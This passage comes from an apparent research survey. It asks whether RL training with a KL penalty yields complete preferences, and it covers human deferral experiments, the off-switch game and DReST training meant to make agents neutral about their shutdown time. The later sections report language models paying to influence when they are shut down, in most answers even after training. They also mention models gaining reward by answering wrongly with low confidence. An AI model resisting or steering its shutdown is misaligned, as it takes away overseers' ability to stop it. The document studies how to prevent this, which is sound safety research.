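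A stated probability is a more precise hedge. Che and colleagues propose that models answer every question in training and report a confidence c from 0 to 1. The report earns 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. With a 40% chance of being right, a report of 0.4 earns 0.76 on average, a report of 0 earns 0.60 and a report of 0.9 earns 0.51. The reward thus ranks every possible report, with the honest one first. They add a separate reward for being correct, because otherwise a model could gain by getting hard questions wrong and reporting low confidence. Abstention happens only after training, when the software withholds answers whose confidence is below a cutoff. The developers choose that cutoff, so even frequent abstention wouldn't be evidence about how the model ranks its answers.

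People's hedges can also fit complete preferences. For 100 of the 138 people in the gift-card experiment described earlier, Gerasimou found that their choices from 50 menus came close to maximizing a complete ranking with ties allowed. The best-fitting ranking included at least one tie for 83% of those 100. Someone who says "either would do" may therefore be indifferent between the options.

### Asking for a coin flip

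People can also hedge between two options by letting chance decide. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used this to look for preferential gaps. Their subjects made 21 choices between two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls, and could win €15 by drawing their chosen colour. Subjects knew the first urn's mixture, which went from all red to all black in steps of five balls over the 21 choices. The second urn's mixture was unknown and never changed. Subjects could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", and a fair random device would then choose for them.

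Someone who treats the unknown urn as having a single chance of winning, say 50%, should be indifferent at most once, when the known urn offers the same chance. Several theories with complete preferences also allow indifference at most once, including some in which people dislike unknown odds. But someone who thinks any chance from 40% to 60% is possible, and who prefers an urn only if it is better on every estimate in that range, may be unable to rank the urns in five of the 21 choices.

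About half the subjects chose the random device more than once. To check whether they were just careless or insensitive to small differences, Cettolin and Riedl ran another experiment with known risks and a safe payment, and subjects hardly ever chose the device more than once. This suggests that the unknown odds led to the repeated choices in the first experiment, although Agranov and Ortoleva found that most people repeatedly mixed a lottery with a sure payment. Wording may partly explain the difference, since Cettolin and Riedl described the random option as indifference.

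Some people also like to randomize. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva et al., 2022) describes a later experiment in which Cettolin and Riedl charged a small price for the random device. Half of the subjects who had used it more than once never paid for it, which fits incomplete preferences. About a third always paid, which fits a taste for randomizing.

Agranov and Ortoleva later let people set the probability of receiving each of two lotteries in steps of ten percentage points, and found that many chose to randomize across wide ranges of sure payments. They noted that this could be explained by incomplete preferences or by complete preferences that violate independence. The KL-regularized objective also violates independence.

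### Deferring in order to learn

An agent with complete preferences can have a good reason to let someone else decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

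Suppose the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 40% and −1 with probability 60%, the same odds as in the abstention example. Acting at once is worth −0.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the action's value and chooses well, deferring is worth 0.4 on average, because the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. The robot ranks deferring first, switching off second and acting last, so it has no preferential gap.

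Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value. A robot that was already certain of the action's value would gain nothing by deferring.

The value of deferring also depends on the human's reliability. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring in the example is worth 0.4 − e, so the robot does better to switch itself off once e exceeds 0.4. If the action had a 90% chance of being good, acting at once would be worth 0.8 and deferring 0.9 − e, so the robot would do better to act without asking once e exceeded 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't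 give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot that is too uncertain will ask too often to be useful.

The preferential gap may also be the human's. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a person's tastes from her past choices, for example between risotto recipes. They extend the model to people who can't compare some recipes, because the difference is too small to notice or because they judge recipes by more than one standard. A robot with complete preferences might then defer to someone whose preferences are incomplete.

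A language model can learn to defer without doing any of this reasoning. If training rewards deferring with 0.4 and acting with −0.2, and the reference model defers 2% of the time, a policy that can only act or defer will defer 89% of the time at the optimum with β = 0.1. It would defer just as often if raters scored deferring 0.6 higher only because they liked the sound of "it's up to you".

### Deferring because no option is best

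Costa-Gomes and colleagues retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't choose between them and left without either. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

Georgios Gerasimou's model of dominant choice uses incomplete preferences to explain why Schelling bought neither encyclopedia. In the model, a person chooses an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers. If Schelling had been indifferent between the encyclopedias, he could have bought either. If he had a preferential gap between them, neither was at least as good as the other, so he would defer.

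Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested this with five headsets of similar price but different features. Subjects saw all 26 menus containing two to five headsets. Some had to choose a headset every time, while others could instead select "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each subject, who made a final choice from it. One subject in four received the headset they chose. Recipients who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost £4 or £6.

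The main results cover 282 people. Of the 154 who could defer, 35% did so at least once, typically on almost half the menus. When they did choose, 71% of the people who could defer never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. A model of dominant choice with incomplete preferences fitted better than a complete ranking for 81% of the people who deferred at least once, and fitted perfectly for 30% of them. But a complete ranking was the better fit for 71% of everyone who could defer, mostly because they never deferred.

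One subject chose headset v from a menu of v, w and y, and headset z from a menu of z, w and y, but deferred when the menu contained only v and z, and again when it contained all four. The subject seems to have preferred both v and z to w and y, but to have had no preference between v and z.

In the first experiment, subjects could try out the headsets before their final choice, so deferring might have been a way to get information, as it is for the robot. In the second, subjects received no new information but deferred about as often, so they probably didn't defer to get information in most cases. However, deferring was also cheaper in the second experiment, and subjects could still use the time to think the choice over. Costa-Gomes and colleagues say that deferral alone can't identify incomplete preferences.

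An earlier experiment by Danan and Ziegelmeyer combined deferral with sweetening. Subjects could commit to a lottery or a sum of money right away, or wait a week and then choose. Those who committed right away got slightly better prizes. Danan and Ziegelmeyer inferred a gap when a subject preferred waiting over either improved option. Cettolin and Riedl point out that this inference also assumes a link between gaps and a wish to keep one's options open.

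### The menu test

Schelling's story suggests a way to distinguish a gap from a high ranking for deferral. An agent with a gap between A and B, which likes both, should:

- take A when the menu offers only A and the chance to defer;
- take B when the menu offers only B and the chance to defer;
- defer when the menu offers both.

An agent that follows Luce's rule with fixed weights can't defer more often when an option is added. If A has weight 9 and deferring has weight 1, the agent defers 10% of the time when A is the only alternative. Adding B with weight 9 lowers that to 1 in 19, or about 5%. B's weight is positive, so adding it always reduces every other option's share. The same is true of any agent that chooses by a complete ranking, even if the ranking changes at random from one moment to the next. Whenever deferring ranks above both A and B, it also ranks above A, so adding B can't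 make the agent defer more often.

Menus with only one option are essential to the test because they help identify people who defer for reasons unrelated to comparing options. In their first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues included menus with a single headset, and 58 people deferred on at least one of them, even though waiting could only cost them money. The researchers excluded these people from the main analysis because their other deferrals were hard to interpret, but report that including them doesn't change the main results. The second experiment had no single-headset menus, so it couldn't identify such people.

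An agent that defers to learn which option is better can also pass the menu test without having a gap. Suppose that one of A and B is worth 3 and the other is worth 1, that only the human knows which, and that asking reduces the payoff by 0.5. When only A is available, the agent expects 2 from taking it and 1.5 from asking, so it takes A. The same goes for B. When both are available, taking either one is still worth 2, but asking is worth 2.5 because the human will pick the better one. The agent therefore defers only when it has both options, even though it compares everything by expected value. Sweetening wouldn't distinguish it from an agent with a gap, because adding 0.1 to A's value makes taking A worth 2.1 and asking worth 2.55, so the agent still asks.

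"Defer" leads to different results on different menus. An experimenter can prevent this problem by making deferral uninformative, for example by letting a coin decide or giving the agent nothing. An agent that deferred to get information would then take A or B, but one that deferred because neither option is best might continue to defer.

### Running the test on a language model

If an experimenter creates the menus by blocking some outputs to a single prompt, a KL-regularized optimum has to follow Luce's rule, so it can't show the pattern of a preferential gap. But an experimenter would probably write three prompts, one offering A, one offering B and one offering both, and deferral could have a different weight in each.

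Suppose that the reference model seldom defers when it has one option but often does when it has two, as people do in its training text. Suppose also that raters dislike deferral when there is nothing to decide and like it when there is. At β = 1, the optimum might look like this:

| Prompt | Reference model defers | Reward for deferring, relative to taking an option | Optimum defers |
|---|---|---|---|
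| Offers only A | 5% | −1 | 2% |
| Offers only B | 5% | −1 | 2% |
| Offers A and B | 30% | +1 | 54% |

These results look much like Schelling's, but they all come from a complete ranking of the outputs to each prompt. If the experimenter instead kept the prompt that offers both options and blocked the answer "B", the policy would defer more often, not less. If the reference model chose A and B equally often, the policy's deferral rate would rise from 54% to 70%. So the same policy passes the test when each menu is a separate prompt but fails it when the menus are made by blocking outputs.

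Neither version is decisive by itself. Blocking outputs can't reveal a gap in a policy of this kind, whatever the model would do if someone offered it only A. Separate prompts are closer to what we normally mean by offering a choice, but they can produce the pattern merely because the model has learned that people ask for guidance when they see two options.

We can check for that habit by offering A alongside a slightly worse version of A. A model that defers whenever it sees two options will defer here too, whereas a model with a gap between A and B should take A because it prefers A to the worse version, just as the headset subject chose v from a menu of v, w and y. The experimenter would also need to carry out the model's choices, vary the wording and make deferral uninformative. If the model still took A alone, took B alone, took A over its worse version and deferred between A and B,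 that would be good evidence of a gap between A and B as outcomes, even though a complete ranking of texts could explain its answer to each prompt.

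## Whether a scalar reward can train preferential gaps on purpose

Any preferential gaps that result from training with an ordinary reward are a side effect, but Thornley and colleagues designed Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST, to produce them on purpose. A trajectory is everything that happens between an agent's start and its shutdown, and its length is the time this takes. DReST is meant to train an agent that prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but lacks a preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. Such an agent would reliably collect two coins rather than one before an early shutdown, but would choose at random between an early shutdown and a late one.

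### How DReST works

The agent goes through the same environment many times. Each run is a mini-episode, and the whole series is a meta-episode. In the i-th mini-episode, collecting a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(N − (i−1)/k) · (c/m)

In the second factor, m is the highest total value of coins the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it has chosen. Dividing by m means that, before the discount, the best short trajectory and the best long trajectory each earn 1, so neither length has an advantage.

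The first factor is the discount. N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in which the agent chose this length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Each repeat of a length adds 1 to the exponent, which lowers the reward for choosing that length again. The term (i−1)/k is the number of times each length would have come up so far if all were equally common. Subtracting it stops rewards from shrinking just because the series goes on. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has chosen the long run eight times and the short run twice. The discount is then 0.9³, or 0.729, for another long run and 0.9⁻³, or about 1.372, for another short one. After five of each, both discounts would be 1.

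An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate between lengths. DReST therefore requires that the agent can't tell the mini-episodes apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in each. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that the lower reward for repetition trains the agent to vary its choice of length, and the lack of memory prevents it from doing so deterministically.

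The smallest case has two lengths and two mini-episodes. If λ is 0.9 and the agent always collects as much as it can, the rewards are:

| First run | Second run | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 1 | 0.949 | 1.949 |
| Long | Long | 1 | 0.949 | 1.949 |
| Short | Long | 1 | 1.054 | 2.054 |
| Long | Short | 1 | 1.054 | 2.054 |

An agent that chooses the long run with probability p each time chooses one long and one short run with probability 2p(1−p). Under DReST, its expected total is 1.949 if it always chooses the same length, 1.968 if p is 0.9, and 2.001 if p is 0.5, which is the unique maximum. An ordinary reward that scored both lengths equally would give every value of p the same total, so the agent would have no reason to randomize.

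Thornley and colleagues prove that in any meta-episode with more than one mini-episode, every policy that maximizes expected DReST return collects as much as possible given the length it has chosen, and chooses each available length with equal probability. It collects as much as possible because the discount is always positive, so collecting a larger share of the coins always raises the return. To prove that the probabilities are equal, they take a policy that chooses one length more often than another and make the two equally likely in the last mini-episode, then in the last two, and so on back to the first. Each step raises the expected return. An agent that can't tell the mini-episodes apart couldn't follow the intermediate policies, but it can follow the final one, which uses the same probabilities in every mini-episode.

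### Why the result would be a gap

An appendix to the paper argues that choosing evenly between the best short run and the best long run reflects a preferential gap rather than indifference. It considers three runs: a short one with a coin of value 1, a long one with the same coin, and a long one with a coin of value 2. A DReST agent should always choose the second long run over the first, but should choose at random between the short run and either long one. As in the earlier example with x, y and z, indifference can't explain all three choices, so at least one of the random ones reflects a preferential gap.

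It may seem puzzling that a scalar reward can train this pattern. The explanation is that m depends on which runs are available:

| Runs on offer | Rewards before the discount |
|---|---|
| Long with coin 1, long with coin 2 | 0.5 and 1 |
| Short with coin 1, long with coin 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Short with coin 1, long with coin 2 | 1 and 1 |

Each row is a complete ranking of the available runs. But the long run with coin 1 earns 0.5 in the first row and 1 in the second, and no set of fixed rewards, one per run, would produce all three rankings. DReST can train a gap because a scalar reward can give the same outcome different numbers in different situations.

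This also makes the gap much wider than an ordinary KL-regularized policy's threshold gaps, which close when the reward is large enough. If the coin in the long run were worth 1,000, m would also be 1,000, and the best long run would still earn 1.

Thornley and colleagues observed all three choices, but not in the same agent. In a small environment called "Around the Corner", DReST agents consistently chose a long run with coin 2 over a long run with coin 1, and chose at random between the long run with coin 2 and a short run with coin 1. In another, "One Coin Only", separately trained agents chose at random between a short and a long run with the same coin. A preferential gap has to belong to one agent, so the tabular experiments don't show that any agent had one, though the researchers expect that a single agent trained in both environments would make all three choices.

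### Simple agents in gridworlds

The environments are gridworlds, in which an agent moves up, down, left or right to collect coins before its time runs out. Each contains a button that delays shutdown. In the main example, a run lasts 4 steps, or 8 if the agent moves onto the button. The most valuable coin the agent can reach is worth 2 in a 4-step run and 3 in an 8-step run.

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with a conventional reward equal to the value of the coins. All the agents learned by tabular REINFORCE, which stores separate action probabilities for every state instead of using a neural network. Each agent completed 2,048 meta-episodes of 64 mini-episodes. They measured neutrality as the entropy of the agent's choice between lengths, which is 1 bit for an even split between two lengths and 0 for a fixed choice. They measured usefulness as the expected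 share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length it chose.

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

An entropy of 0.995 corresponds to a split of about 54 to 46. The DReST agents usually collected the coin worth 3 when they pressed the button and the coin worth 2 when they didn't press it. Results were similar in eight other gridworlds. In one of them, the best coin was so hard to find that neither kind of agent learned to collect it, but the DReST agents still chose evenly between the lengths.

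In a gridworld called "Royal Road", the agent can commit to a length at many points. DReST makes only the overall probabilities of the lengths even, so the odds at any one square may be far from even. An observer who treated single moves as the options could therefore find preferences that disappear when the options are whole trajectories.

The even split depends on dividing by the right m, which developers may not know for complicated tasks. Thornley and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving out the division in a gridworld where one length offered a coin worth 1 and the other a coin worth between 0.01 and 100. Entropy stayed above 0.5 for every value of the second coin from 0.1 to 10. They suggest estimating m from the returns that agents achieve, and lowering λ if the estimate is too rough.

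The number of mini-episodes helps explain why the range is so wide. With only two mini-episodes and λ at 0.9, always choosing the long run would be the best policy if it were worth about 11% more than the short one. But if an agent had chosen the long run in 63 mini-episodes, choosing it again in a 64th would earn 0.036 times the usual reward, while a first short run would earn 27.6 times the usual reward. In tests of 40 combinations of λ and meta-episode size, strong discounts and long meta-episodes, which produce such large rewards, made training unstable and reduced usefulness, while weak discounts and short meta-episodes left agents less neutral.

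### Neural networks and language models

Cullen and colleagues tested whether DReST works for agents that have to generalize. They trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on 200 new ones. Each result is the average of five training runs with different random seeds.

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, conventional reward | 0.000 | 0.667 |
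| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, conventional reward | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

The DReST agents were more useful on the new gridworlds, although the conventionally trained ones did better on the gridworlds used in training. Cullen and colleagues suggest that random choice helped prevent overfitting. The neutrality scores are averages, so we can't infer from them how evenly the agents chose in any single gridworld. An average of 0.75 could come from a split of about 79 to 21 in every gridworld, or from even splits in three-quarters of them and a fixed choice in the rest.

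They also fine-tuned four language models: Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 12B, Granite 4.2 8B and gpt-oss-20b. Each prompt described a task and let the model choose when it would be shut down and how good its work would be. In one example, an analysis could score 5 or 3 if shutdown came after 50,000 timesteps, and 9 or 7 if it came after 100,000. A model with the intended preferences would choose at random between the analyses scoring 5 and 9 and avoid the other two. About 15% of the 2,048 training prompts offered only one piece of work for each shutdown time.

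The test used 500 prompts about kinds of task that were absent from training:

| Model | Neutrality before training | After conventional training | After DReST | Usefulness after DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.231 | 0.031 | 0.798 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.759 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.118 | 0.058 | 0.648 | 0.990 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.079 | 0.036 | 0.880 | 0.993 |

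The estimates come from eight answers to each prompt. With so few answers, even a model that chose perfectly evenly would average only about 0.90, so the score for gpt-oss-20b is close to the highest we could expect.

These results come closer to showing a gap in a single agent than the tabular results do. The same model almost always chose better work over worse at a given length, but often chose at random between lengths that offered work of different quality. However, an average over many tasks can't show whether the model would still choose at random between a particular pair if the longer option improved. A cleaner test would hold the short option fixed and improve the long one step by step.

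### The October 2026 correction

The language-model results above come from Cullen and colleagues' October 2026 revision. In an earlier version, from July, they tested two smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They reported that DReST roughly halved the average probability that a model would pay to change when it was shut down. Qwen's average dropped from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's dropped from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from 0.59 to 0.01 for Qwen and from 0.53 to zero for Llama. Cullen and colleagues later found that the order of the options partly explained some of the results. They then reran the experiments with larger models, randomized the order, and had the models reason briefly before answering.

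The order of the options can make a model appear to have no preference. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. If half the prompts list the short run first and half list the long run first, the pooled answers split evenly and have an entropy of 1, even though the model never chose at random.

To check for this, Cullen and colleagues measured the entropy of four answers given with the options in the same order and compared it with the entropy of four answers split between two orders. For the DReST models, keeping the order fixed lowered the entropy estimate by at most 0.04, or 0.06 for Granite, so nearly all of the randomness remained.

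### From trajectories to lotteries

Outside a gridworld, an agent seldom knows exactly when it will be shut down, so it chooses between lotteries that assign different probabilities to trajectories. Preferential gaps between trajectories restrict the preferences it can have between lotteries.

Thornley and colleagues conclude that an agent without circular preferences would have no preference between any two lotteries that share only some of their possible lengths. Their example is an agent that prefers more money when two trajectories have the same length. Lottery A always pays $3 and ends after one step. Lottery B pays $2 after one step with probability two-thirds and $5 after two steps otherwise. A pays more two-thirds of the time, and the rest of the time the agent has no preference between the results. They construct a chain of six lotteries, starting with A, in which each beats the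 next in this same way and the last beats A. An agent that preferred the winner in all six comparisons would therefore have circular preferences.

Lotteries that share the same possible lengths are different, and they are the ones that matter for shutdown. The proposal assumes that an agent that lacks a preference between lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues compare an agent that violates this assumption to someone who freely lets a coin decide between two options and then pays to bias the coin. They prove that another available policy would do better by the agent's own preferences, because the agent could have made the same shift without giving anything up, by changing how often it picked each option when it chose freely. They infer that training will tend to remove this behavior from capable agents.

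Cullen and colleagues tested this on prompts unlike any in training. In one, the model is drafting a case brief and has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when the brief would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. By spending time on a script, it can change these chances to 25% and 75%, but the brief would then score only 1 or 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, although the brief is worse at each shutdown time. A model that maximizes expected score would write the script, and a neutral model wouldn't. The share of answers that paid to influence shutdown was:

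| Model | Before training | After conventional training | After DReST | After DReST, when the gain was small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 80.5% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.7% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81.4% | 86.1% | 66.2% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93.4% | 94.4% | 75.4% | 71.2% |

Compared with conventional training, DReST lowered the share by 5 to 20 percentage points on the main test. It lowered the share by 17 to 27 points on a second set of prompts, where influencing shutdown raised the expected score by at most 0.6.

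Several results count against the explanation that DReST did this by making every choice noisier. The DReST models still influenced shutdown in at least 94.6% of answers when doing so improved the work at one shutdown time without making it worse at the other. They influenced it in at most 7.8% when doing so lowered both the expected score and the score at each shutdown time. On the second set of prompts, Qwen's share fell from 62.1% before training to 44.6%, whereas added noise could not have moved it past 50%. Raising the untrained Qwen model's sampling temperature to 1.6 changed its shares by no more than about two points. This comparison is weaker, because no temperature that Cullen and colleagues tried made the model choose between lengths as randomly as DReST did.

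DReST therefore moved the models in the predicted direction, but on the main test all four still gave something up to influence shutdown in at least about two-thirds of their answers. An agent that had no preferences between lengths and met the assumption about costly shifts would never do this. Either the models learned only part of the intended pattern, or a lack of preference between definite lengths doesn't carry over to lotteries as reliably as the theory assumes. The models behaved much like agents with gaps when choosing between definite lengths, but when choosing between lotteries they more often did what a maximizer of expected score would do. Such a maximizer has no gaps, because it ranks all lotteries by expected score.

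### Whether the KL penalty contributes

The randomness in these experiments comes from the reward. Thornley and colleagues trained their tabular agents without a KL penalty. Like Cullen and colleagues, they mention such a penalty only as an alternative to DReST.

The language-model results support this whatever the details of the training algorithm. The conventionally trained models differed from the DReST models only in their reward, so any penalty would have applied to both. Yet only the DReST models became neutral. A penalty for leaving the starting model would also have discouraged neutrality, because the starting models already chose one length fairly reliably, with entropies between 0.03 and 0.23.

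If a developer added a KL penalty to DReST, the gaps would depend on the definition of preference. Suppose a short run can produce work scoring 5 or 3, a long run can produce work scoring 10 or 6, the reference policy is equally likely to choose any of the four, and β is 0.1 for each mini-episode. The optimal policy would choose the better result at each length about 49% of the time and each worse result about 1% of the time. If preferring an option requires choosing it with certainty, the agent is indifferent among all four, as it is whenever a KL penalty keeps every option possible. If preferring an option requires choosing it more than 75% of the time, the agent prefers the better result at each length and has no preference between the lengths.

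To find out whether this is a gap, an experimenter could offer only the short run scoring 5 and the long run scoring 6. If training includes that choice as a separate prompt, m for the long run is 6 and the optimal policy chooses each run half the time. The agent then has no preference between the short run and either long run, but prefers one long run to the other, so it has a gap. If the experimenter instead blocked the other two answers to the original prompt, the policy would choose the short run 98% of the time. Its choices would fit a complete ranking in which the two better results tie above the two worse ones.

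### A complete ranking of meta-episodes

DReST gives every meta-episode a total reward, so it ranks all of them with no gaps. In the two-run example, short–long and long–short tie for first, and short–short and long–long tie for second. Within a meta-episode, though, the reward gives no fixed ranking of short and long runs, because a long run gets 1.054 after a short run and 0.949 after another long one.

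Whether the preferences behind DReST are complete therefore depends on which options are compared. The reward gives a complete ordering of whole meta-episodes, but an agent that follows the optimal policy in every environment has preferential gaps between single trajectories of different lengths. These can both be true of the same training run.

The two descriptions suggest different explanations of the agent's behavior. An agent might have a complete preference for varied meta-episodes and randomize only because it can't remember what it has already done. Or it might have learned nothing about meta-episodes and lack a preference between lengths. It would make the same choices in separate mini-episodes in both cases.

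An experimenter could try to distinguish an agent that wants variety from one with a preferential gap between lengths by giving the trained agent a record of its earlier choices. An agent that wants variety would start to alternate. An agent with a gap would have no reason to use the record and could go on choosing at random. The difference matters for deployed agents that keep a memory, because an agent that alternated would reliably choose a late shutdown after an early one. Under the strict definition, it would then have a preference between the two lengths, though the preference would reverse from run to run.

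### Objections to neutrality as a goal

Even if DReST can train gaps, developers may not want them. A perfectly neutral agent ignores any benefit of a longer run, however large, so it can forgo large gains. In the case-brief example, if the late brief scored 100 instead of 9, and 98 after the model had spent time on the script, writing the script would raise the expected score from about 37 to about 74. A neutral agent would still refuse, because writing the script would slightly lower its score at each shutdown time.

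Cullen and colleagues cite Thornley's argument that neutral agents can still be useful. Such an agent acts roughly as though it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown happens. A person who was certain that she couldn't change the date of her death could still work hard and plan for the future. So neutrality needn't make an agent idle, but it is still a drawback when extending the run is worth a lot. The usefulness scores of 0.99 don't cover those cases either, since they measure performance given the length chosen. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which they plan to test.

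DReST had the greatest effect, and the trained models came nearest to neutrality, when influencing shutdown would raise the expected score only slightly. This limits how much score an agent gives up by being neutral, but it also limits the protection against agents resisting shutdown, because an agent has the strongest reason to resist when it has a lot to gain.

Good performance in training also may not determine what an agent does elsewhere. Thorstad sets out an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), who assume, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behavior on the states it visits in training. They construct new situations in which most of those reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. If the assumption held for DReST, the theorem about optimal policies would offer little reassurance, because it covers only behavior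 under the training reward.

The assumption is strong, since networks may learn some patterns much more easily than others. Thornley and colleagues argue that neutrality is simple and easy to reward accurately, so it may generalize better than a complicated goal such as doing what people want. They concede that it might be hard to train for the same reasons that alignment is hard. So far, random choice between lengths has carried over well to new tasks in the same format, with entropies of 0.65 to 0.88, but refusing to give anything up for a later shutdown has carried over only partly.

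## Whether training in practice leaves complete preferences

The implicit reward and the threshold gaps come from the formula for the exact optimum of the KL-regularized objective. Real training runs stop before reaching that optimum, use one network for every prompt, and often apply a different penalty from the one in the formula, or none. The trained model's probabilities still give a complete ranking, but it may not match the reward's.

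### Stopping early and sharing a network

Training starts at the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero, and moves away from it in small steps. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each output has its own adjustable score, and the policy's probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Each update changes an output's score in proportion to the output's probability multiplied by its reward minus the average reward.

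In the three-output example, the average reward under the reference policy is 0.8, so the first update raises A's score by 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.12 units and B's by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 units. The KL penalty doesn't affect this update because its gradient is zero at the reference policy. After the update, the implicit reward ranks A and B equally, although A's reward is twice B's. If the reference policy had given A a probability of 5% and B 65%, the implicit reward would have ranked B above A after the first update. Later updates correct this as A becomes more common. But training that learns from sampled outputs may never sample a rare one, in which case that output's reward has no effect.

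Stopping early can also have the same effect as a KL penalty. Suppose each training step, without any penalty, multiplies every output's probability by exp(0.01·r) and rescales. After 100 steps, the policy is π_ref·exp(r)/Z, which is the KL-regularized optimum at β = 1. After 400 steps, it is the optimum at β = 0.25. The width of a threshold gap may therefore depend on the run's length as much as on β.

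Sharing a network across prompts can reverse the order of outputs on individual prompts. Suppose two equally common prompts each allow outputs A and B, the reference policy is evenly split on both, and the network can only shift the odds by the same amount on both. A's reward is 1 higher on the first prompt, and B's is 0.4 higher on the second. The best shared policy has an implicit reward that is 0.3 higher for A on both prompts, which is the wrong order for the second. In a more extreme case, Che and colleagues produced an abstention collapse, in which learning to refuse hard questions spread to easy ones.

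### Penalties with the wrong gradient

Developers can't sum over every possible text to compute the KL penalty, so they estimate it from texts sampled from the model. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that training with an estimate that is right on average can still move the policy in the wrong direction.

The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for a sampled output y. Many programs add it to the training loss and differentiate it. But a change in the policy affects both the log-ratio of each output and how often the model samples that output. Differentiating the estimate captures only the first effect, which averages to zero because the probabilities must add up to one. The estimate therefore adds only noise to the gradient, and a developer who reports β = 0.1 has effectively trained at β = 0.

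A popular alternative adds π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 to the log-ratio, which makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. GRPO, a widely used method that compares several responses to the same prompt, puts this estimate in the loss. Tang and Munos show that its gradient belongs to the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), and that the policy therefore converges to a different optimum:

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

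The constant λ, which is greater than any of the rewards, makes the probabilities sum to one. In the three-output example at β = 1, λ is about 2.257:

| Output | Reward | Optimum, intended penalty | Optimum, reversed penalty | Implicit reward, intended penalty | Implicit reward, reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.277 | 0.390 | 1.018 | 1.360 |
| B | 1 | 0.611 | 0.477 | 0.018 | −0.228 |
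| C | 0 | 0.112 | 0.133 | −0.982 | −0.814 |

The implicit reward still ranks the outputs correctly, because β/(λ − r) rises with r, but the differences between outputs are wrong. A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1.59 and B's exceeds C's by 0.59, while both differences in r are 1.

Reversing the penalty also changes the reward advantage needed to reach the 75% threshold. With the intended penalty at β = 1, an output needs an advantage of 1.10 over an equally common one, whatever their rewards. With the reversed penalty, the required advantage is twice the distance from the better output's reward to λ, so it shrinks as that reward rises. If λ is 2.257, the required advantage is 2.51 when the better output has a reward of 1 and 0.51 when it has a reward of 2.

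The reversed penalty also leaves bad outputs much more common. In the earlier example with β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 2, the odds against the worse output are about 40 to one instead of 485 million to one, so an observer could easily learn the order from samples.

These figures apply to a single choice among whole outputs. For long texts, programs usually compute the estimate token by token and ignore how each token affects the penalties that come later. Tang and Munos show that the result isn't the gradient of any divergence between distributions over whole texts, so the formula is only a rough guide for long texts.

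*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) compared these choices by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at β = 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Subtracting the simple log-ratio from the reward, the standard implementation described earlier, gives the right gradient on average. It trained stably and produced the most accurate models. GRPO's version was also stable, but its models were less accurate. Putting the simple log-ratio in the loss made several runs unstable, and putting the less noisy estimate in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β. A published value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the code implements the KL penalty.

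### Training without the penalty

Many developers now leave out the KL penalty when they train models to reason, though there seems to be no published count. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) cites four works that argue for removing it because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason at length. The paper keeps the penalty and explains the disagreement by noting that the argument often concerns models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed easily without the penalty, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this.

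At the exact optimum, a β that small would leave almost no threshold gaps. With equal reference probabilities, a reward advantage of 0.00011 would produce a preference at the 75% threshold. If a model trained this way still chooses at random between outputs with clearly different rewards, the likely cause is unfinished training, not the penalty.

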